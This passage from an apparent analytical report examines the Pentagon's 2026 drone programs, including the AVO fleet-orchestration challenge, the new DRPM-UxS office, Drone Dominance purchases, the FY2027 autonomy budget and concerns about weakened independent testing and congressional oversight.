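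In the case of the 20 requests, whoever gave the operator 20 vehicles and 3 seconds for each decision may have made a more serious mistake than she did. She would still be the easiest person to blame, because the log would show that she approved every request. Investigators could see the other mistake only if the log also recorded how many requests were waiting and how long she had to answer them.

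## New offices, drone purchases and the state of the program

On 29 June 2026, more than five months into the AVO Challenge, Hegseth signed the memo that created DRPM-UxS and put it in charge of most of the Pentagon's drone programs. An orchestrator depends on decisions its developer cannot make alone, such as which commands a boat must accept and how much testing is enough. The memo gave most of those decisions to a single director.

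### The memo of 29 June

Hegseth called DRPM-UxS "the single joint integrator" for the department's unmanned programs. Its portfolio covers small and medium-sized drones, ground vehicles, underwater vehicles, most unmanned boats, counter-drone systems, and software for autonomy and swarming. AVO clearly falls in the software category. The largest existing weapons programs and one Navy boat program stayed outside the portfolio.

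The Department of War memo gives the director five powers that bear directly on AVO:

| Power | What the director can do | Possible effect on an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | Set and enforce common standards for all the department's unmanned vehicles | Makers have to accept commands in a shared format |
| Budgets | Change what the military services request and spend on drones | Money can move to the connecting software |
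| Testing | Oversee tests with troops and decide when a system is ready for mass production | One office judges both the software and the vehicles |
| Safety certification | Write and revise the safety standards | The same office decides how safe is safe enough |
| Fielding | Halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows | One person can stop a faulty product |

The memo also changed the contest's management partway through by putting DAWG, one of the organisers, under the new office. DRPM-UxS began directing DAWG's missions and money at once, though DAWG's staff stayed where they were. DIU, another organiser, became the office's main link with industry.

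The new office started slowly. Hegseth had not named a director when the Pentagon published the memo on 1 July, Federal Times reported. A spokesperson would not tell reporters whether anyone was filling in, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth realigning DOD’s scattered unmanned and autonomy work under new drone boss*. Owen West took over around the start of October. The director has 90 days from appointment to list the programs the office controls and submit a plan for running them. If that period began when West arrived, it ends around New Year, so the office may still have been working out what else it was responsible for when it spoke for AVO in November.

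The Navy created a matching office for its own robotic systems on 5 August. The Department of the Navy (2026) said that years of scattered requirements and purchasing had slowed deliveries and made accountability unclear. It designed the office to work alongside DRPM-UxS, but a company that makes unmanned boats may now have to satisfy two portfolio managers.

### Why common interfaces matter

Suppose five companies make orchestrators and the military uses 40 types of vehicle, each with its own command format. Connecting every orchestrator to every type of vehicle takes 5 × 40 = 200 translation programs, and somebody has to update each one whenever the software on either side changes. With one common format, each orchestrator and each type of vehicle needs one program, for a total of 5 + 40 = 45. A new type of boat then needs one program instead of five.

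Without a common format, the orchestrator companies have to do most of this work. A small company with excellent planning software could lose to a rival whose planning software is worse but who can afford to write more translators.

The format also has to define what each command means. Suppose the rescue worker tells two drones to search at a height of 40 metres, and the coast rises to a cliff 60 metres above the sea. A drone that measures height from the ground beneath it will clear the clifftop by 40 metres, but one that measures from sea level will fly into the cliff 20 metres below the top. The command is valid for both drones, so checking its format would not reveal the problem.

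Hegseth's memo names existing standards for open designs and command messages that the director must enforce, but it sets no deadline for vehicles already in service to comply. Standards also cover only the functions their writers anticipated, so a drone with an unusual sensor needs its own commands until somebody revises the standard. Central control of interfaces can therefore slow the makers of new equipment.

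The Pentagon has built such requirements into a separate contest, DIU's *Suitable Warfighting Adaptive Payloads (SWAP-USV)*, which offers up to $100 million for unmanned boats that each carry at least two drones. By the second test, each company has to supply interface documentation, a kit for outside programmers and a plan for connecting to a control system the government chooses. Military operators then run the boats and drones themselves. DIU also favours entries that combine drones from different makers. If every vehicle purchase came with the same documents, AVO's companies could spend much less time working out how other companies' machines behave.

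Ground vehicles may take longer to join a mixed fleet. According to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo*, the military has found them harder to bring into service than drones or boats, partly because of rough terrain. The article also reports that the Pentagon planned a trial of ground vehicles for mid-October in North Dakota and asked for "hardware-agnostic" software. When the reporter tried the Pentagon's new online drone marketplace in August, its ground-vehicle section was still under development.

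### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The command Hegseth proposed on 30 September would go further than DRPM-UxS by combining the purchase of drones with their use in operations, an approach he calls "warfighting acquisition". Troops, engineers and companies would improve equipment together in short cycles, and decisions and money would be closer to front-line units. This could help an orchestrator a great deal, because an operator who found that the software kept misinterpreting an order could report the problem directly to the people who could fix it.

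Vincent reported that the command would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that normally belong to the Army, Navy and other services. Hegseth also told each military department to create specialist careers in autonomy. Despite the apparent conflict, this fits with AVO's aim of letting people with no special training direct a fleet if specialists maintain the vehicles and ordinary troops give the orders. OFFSET's operators needed many helpers, and an army might need some such helpers permanently.

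DRPM-UxS is supposed to buy drones and help prepare for the command, according to *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team* (Vincent, 2026). Evangelista describes her work there as "laying the foundation" for the command. West runs both DRPM-UxS and Project Agincourt.

The command still lacks a commander and the law that Congress would have to pass, and much else is undecided. Its planned rank has already changed. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described an earlier plan for a "sub-unified" command within an existing one, whereas the September plan gives it its own four-star commander. The announcement left open what would happen to DRPM-UxS. If the command absorbs it, the people who use the drones will also control how the Pentagon buys and tests them, but if the two stay separate, both will have a claim to direct software like AVO.

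### Drone Dominance

While the contest continued, the Pentagon was buying the kind of drones such software might direct. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Drone Dominance, the Pentagon's main program for cheap attack drones, began in December 2025 with plans to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 drones over two years. That comes to about $2,900 each. Companies compete in rounds called Gauntlets, and those with higher scores get larger orders.

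Eleven companies won orders in the first round, which ended in March. They were to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. By mid-June the department had accepted a first batch (Edwards 2026, *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II*). By 25 August, when all the drones should have arrived, the companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 ordered, or 60%, and only three of the 11 had finished, according to the program's public tracker (Roblin 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*).

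Even fewer drones were ready for use. Ukrainian Defense Drones, one of the three, had delivered all 2,000 of its drones, but all of them still had to be inspected.

Roblin thinks a shortage of parts probably caused the late deliveries. American law bars the military from using the cheap Chinese components that Ukraine and Russia put into millions of drones a year, and other suppliers cannot yet make enough motors, batteries, sensors and chips. Program officials knew this when they designed the contest, and they hoped large orders would persuade manufacturers to expand. On that view, late deliveries are an expected part of building an industry, but Replicator had already missed its target partly because of manufacturing delays.

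Terrill (2026) reported in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* that, in the second round, the department had ordered 14,000 drones from Neros, which came first in tests in confined spaces, and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy, which came first at long range. These two orders total almost as many drones as the first-round orders from all 11 companies.

Neros had the best delivery record in that round, finishing its order of 2,400 drones in early July and earning a bonus order for 2,000 more. Perennial had delivered none of its first-round drones by late August. It had taken over another company's place in the contest, which may have complicated its order, and it had supplied other drones directly to military units. Even so, ordering 8,000 drones from Perennial is a large risk.

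The prices also look high for the original plan. Terrill puts Neros's orders from the competition at roughly $100 million. Even if those orders cover all 18,400 drones from both rounds, each drone costs more than $5,400. At that price, $1 billion buys about 184,000 drones, just over half of the 340,000 planned. Later rounds may bring the price down. The third is due to start in spring 2027, and the competition is supposed to end that autumn.

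These purchases make the staffing problem AVO is meant to solve more pressing, though less than the totals suggest. One pilot can fly single-use drones one after another, so a unit with 1,000 of them needs many pilots only if it wants many in the air at once. Neros's new model can fly itself to a target that an operator has selected, which relieves the pilot near the end of a flight. But someone still has to fly the drone close to the target, and the feature does not coordinate it with other vehicles.

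In November the department announced that DRPM-UxS had supplied US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, with more than 25,000 systems in 2026, at a cost of about $782 million. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026), more than 24,000 of these were counter-drone systems. The rest included over 1,300 attack drones and more than 100 boats and underwater vehicles, so only about one in 18 of the systems was the kind of vehicle that an orchestrator for mixed fleets would direct.

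### The budget for autonomy

For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for DAWG. The group had received $225.9 million the year before, according to Task & Purpose, so the request was about 240 times as large. A Pentagon official told the outlet that the request combined money for all unmanned efforts, so some of the increase probably reflects spending previously listed elsewhere in the budget.

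Oliverio breaks down $53.6 billion of the request:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying unmanned vehicles | 16.9 | 32% |
| Counter-drone systems | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supplying forces under threat of attack | 13.5 | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | 8% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 | 8% |

AVO's software fits best under collaborative autonomy. The $4.5 billion for that purpose is much smaller than the other sums, but it is 45 times the maximum prize money in the AVO Challenge. If Congress provided the money, the Pentagon could easily afford to buy a successful orchestrator.

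However, all $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget measures outside the yearly spending bills. Only the remaining $1 billion, still more than four times DAWG's previous budget, was in the regular budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each backed that $1 billion in their versions of the annual defence bill by 3 September, and House appropriators had backed it in their spending bill. Congress had not passed any of these bills.

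The reconciliation money was already in doubt by June, when *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators saw poor prospects for another such bill. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reported that Emil Michael was prepared to consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect drone spending if the bill failed.

In October, Hegseth was still asking for roughly $50 billion through reconciliation, which he called a one-time investment. Oliverio treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion. But the Congressional Research Service lists the $53.6 billion as reconciliation money too, so adding the two figures would probably count much of the same money twice.

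The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports investment in drone technology but argues that it needs steady yearly funding. It notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. The argument applies well to the parts shortage, because a company needs to expect several years of orders before it builds a motor factory, and a single large payment gives it little reason to expect them.

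### Speed and independent checks

Pentagon officials defend central direction mainly as a way to catch up. When the department announced DRPM-UxS, spokesman Sean Parnell said that "the United States must move at the speed this moment demands," according to Seapower Magazine's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). He said adversaries together make millions of unmanned systems a year. West said in November that the office existed to "cut through red tape". Adam Telle, the acting Army secretary, wants units to share what they learn instead of each solving the same problem alone.

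Replicator supports the case for putting vehicles and their control software under one office. The Pentagon chose most of Replicator's vehicles before it chose the software to connect them, and a single office could plan both together. One director is also easier to hold responsible than a dozen program managers, who can blame one another when a boat doesn't work with its control software.

But the memo makes the same director responsible for fast delivery, safety standards and testing. It requires regular production reports and tells other offices that "speed of execution is paramount". The director can halt a faulty system, but doing so means missing the office's own targets. The director must also revise safety standards, and a revision can loosen a standard as well as tighten it.

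The Pentagon's separate testing office is less able to act as a check than it once was. In 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. He argued that the office did redundant work that slowed the delivery of good equipment. Cutting duplicated work need not weaken testing, but 46 people can examine only so many programs, and the number of drone programs is growing.

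Hegseth continued to press for fewer restrictions. At an Army conference in October, he told a panel on Project Agincourt, "I want you to tell me which rules can be signed away." Some purchasing rules do little except cause delay, but others protect people such as the captain who went overboard during the Navy's tests off California. Someone needs to be responsible for telling the two kinds apart when officials look for rules to remove.

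Lawmakers have also had trouble getting information. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would restrict DAWG's funds, along with Hegseth's travel money, until the Pentagon submits reports that earlier defence laws required. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between Congress and the department. The June memo may make this worse. It requires other Pentagon offices to coordinate with DRPM-UxS before discussing its programs with Congress, so an official with doubts about a test would have to go through the office that oversaw it.

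Central direction makes the most sense for interfaces, where a single decision saves every company work. It makes less sense for safety certification, which benefits from a second opinion from someone with no delivery target. The Pentagon could keep the common standards and give certification to a separate office.

### How far the contest has come

The Pentagon had chosen at least some companies by 11 February, when Google withdrew. With 10 days to prepare and six months of tests, the contest should have ended around the third week of August, but it was still unfinished about three months later.

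The Pentagon has apparently published no sprint results, eliminations, prize awards or explanation for the delay, and there has been no public demonstration of any contest entry. No news of the contest seems to have appeared between the November statement and early December, although plans for the new command moved ahead.

In Newsroom America's version of the November statement, the contest "brought industry together to develop and demonstrate" software. The past tense is weak evidence that the companies have finished their demonstrations and that only scoring or contract talks remain. It might equally be a press officer's choice of words.

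Several things could have caused the delay. DAWG came under a new office in June, and DIU changed leaders twice, when West replaced Michael and when West left to lead DRPM-UxS. Losing Google may have required some rearrangement. The software may also have been harder to build than DIU expected, especially once the tests moved from simulation to real vehicles. The reorganisation is the best documented of these possible causes, but no public evidence shows that it delayed the contest.

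The openness of Drone Dominance makes the lack of public information about AVO harder to explain. The Drone Dominance website names and ranks the competing companies and shows how many drones each has delivered, while the competition is still going on. Naming the companies left in AVO, or at least saying how many remain, would seem no more sensitive. DIU was also more open about its boat contest. It published a minimum range of 200 nautical miles and a minimum cruising speed of 10 knots, split the prize money between three sprints, and announced a further $200 million for follow-on contracts.

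Security is a better reason to withhold AVO's test results, because a list of the orders the software misunderstood, or of the conditions in which it lost track of vehicles, would help an enemy. But the department could publish the number of vehicles, the operators' training time and the share of tasks completed without revealing how to defeat the system.

Under the June memo, DRPM-UxS consults the under secretary for intelligence and decides which information about unmanned systems is secret. It will therefore have a large say in how much of the promised results the public sees.
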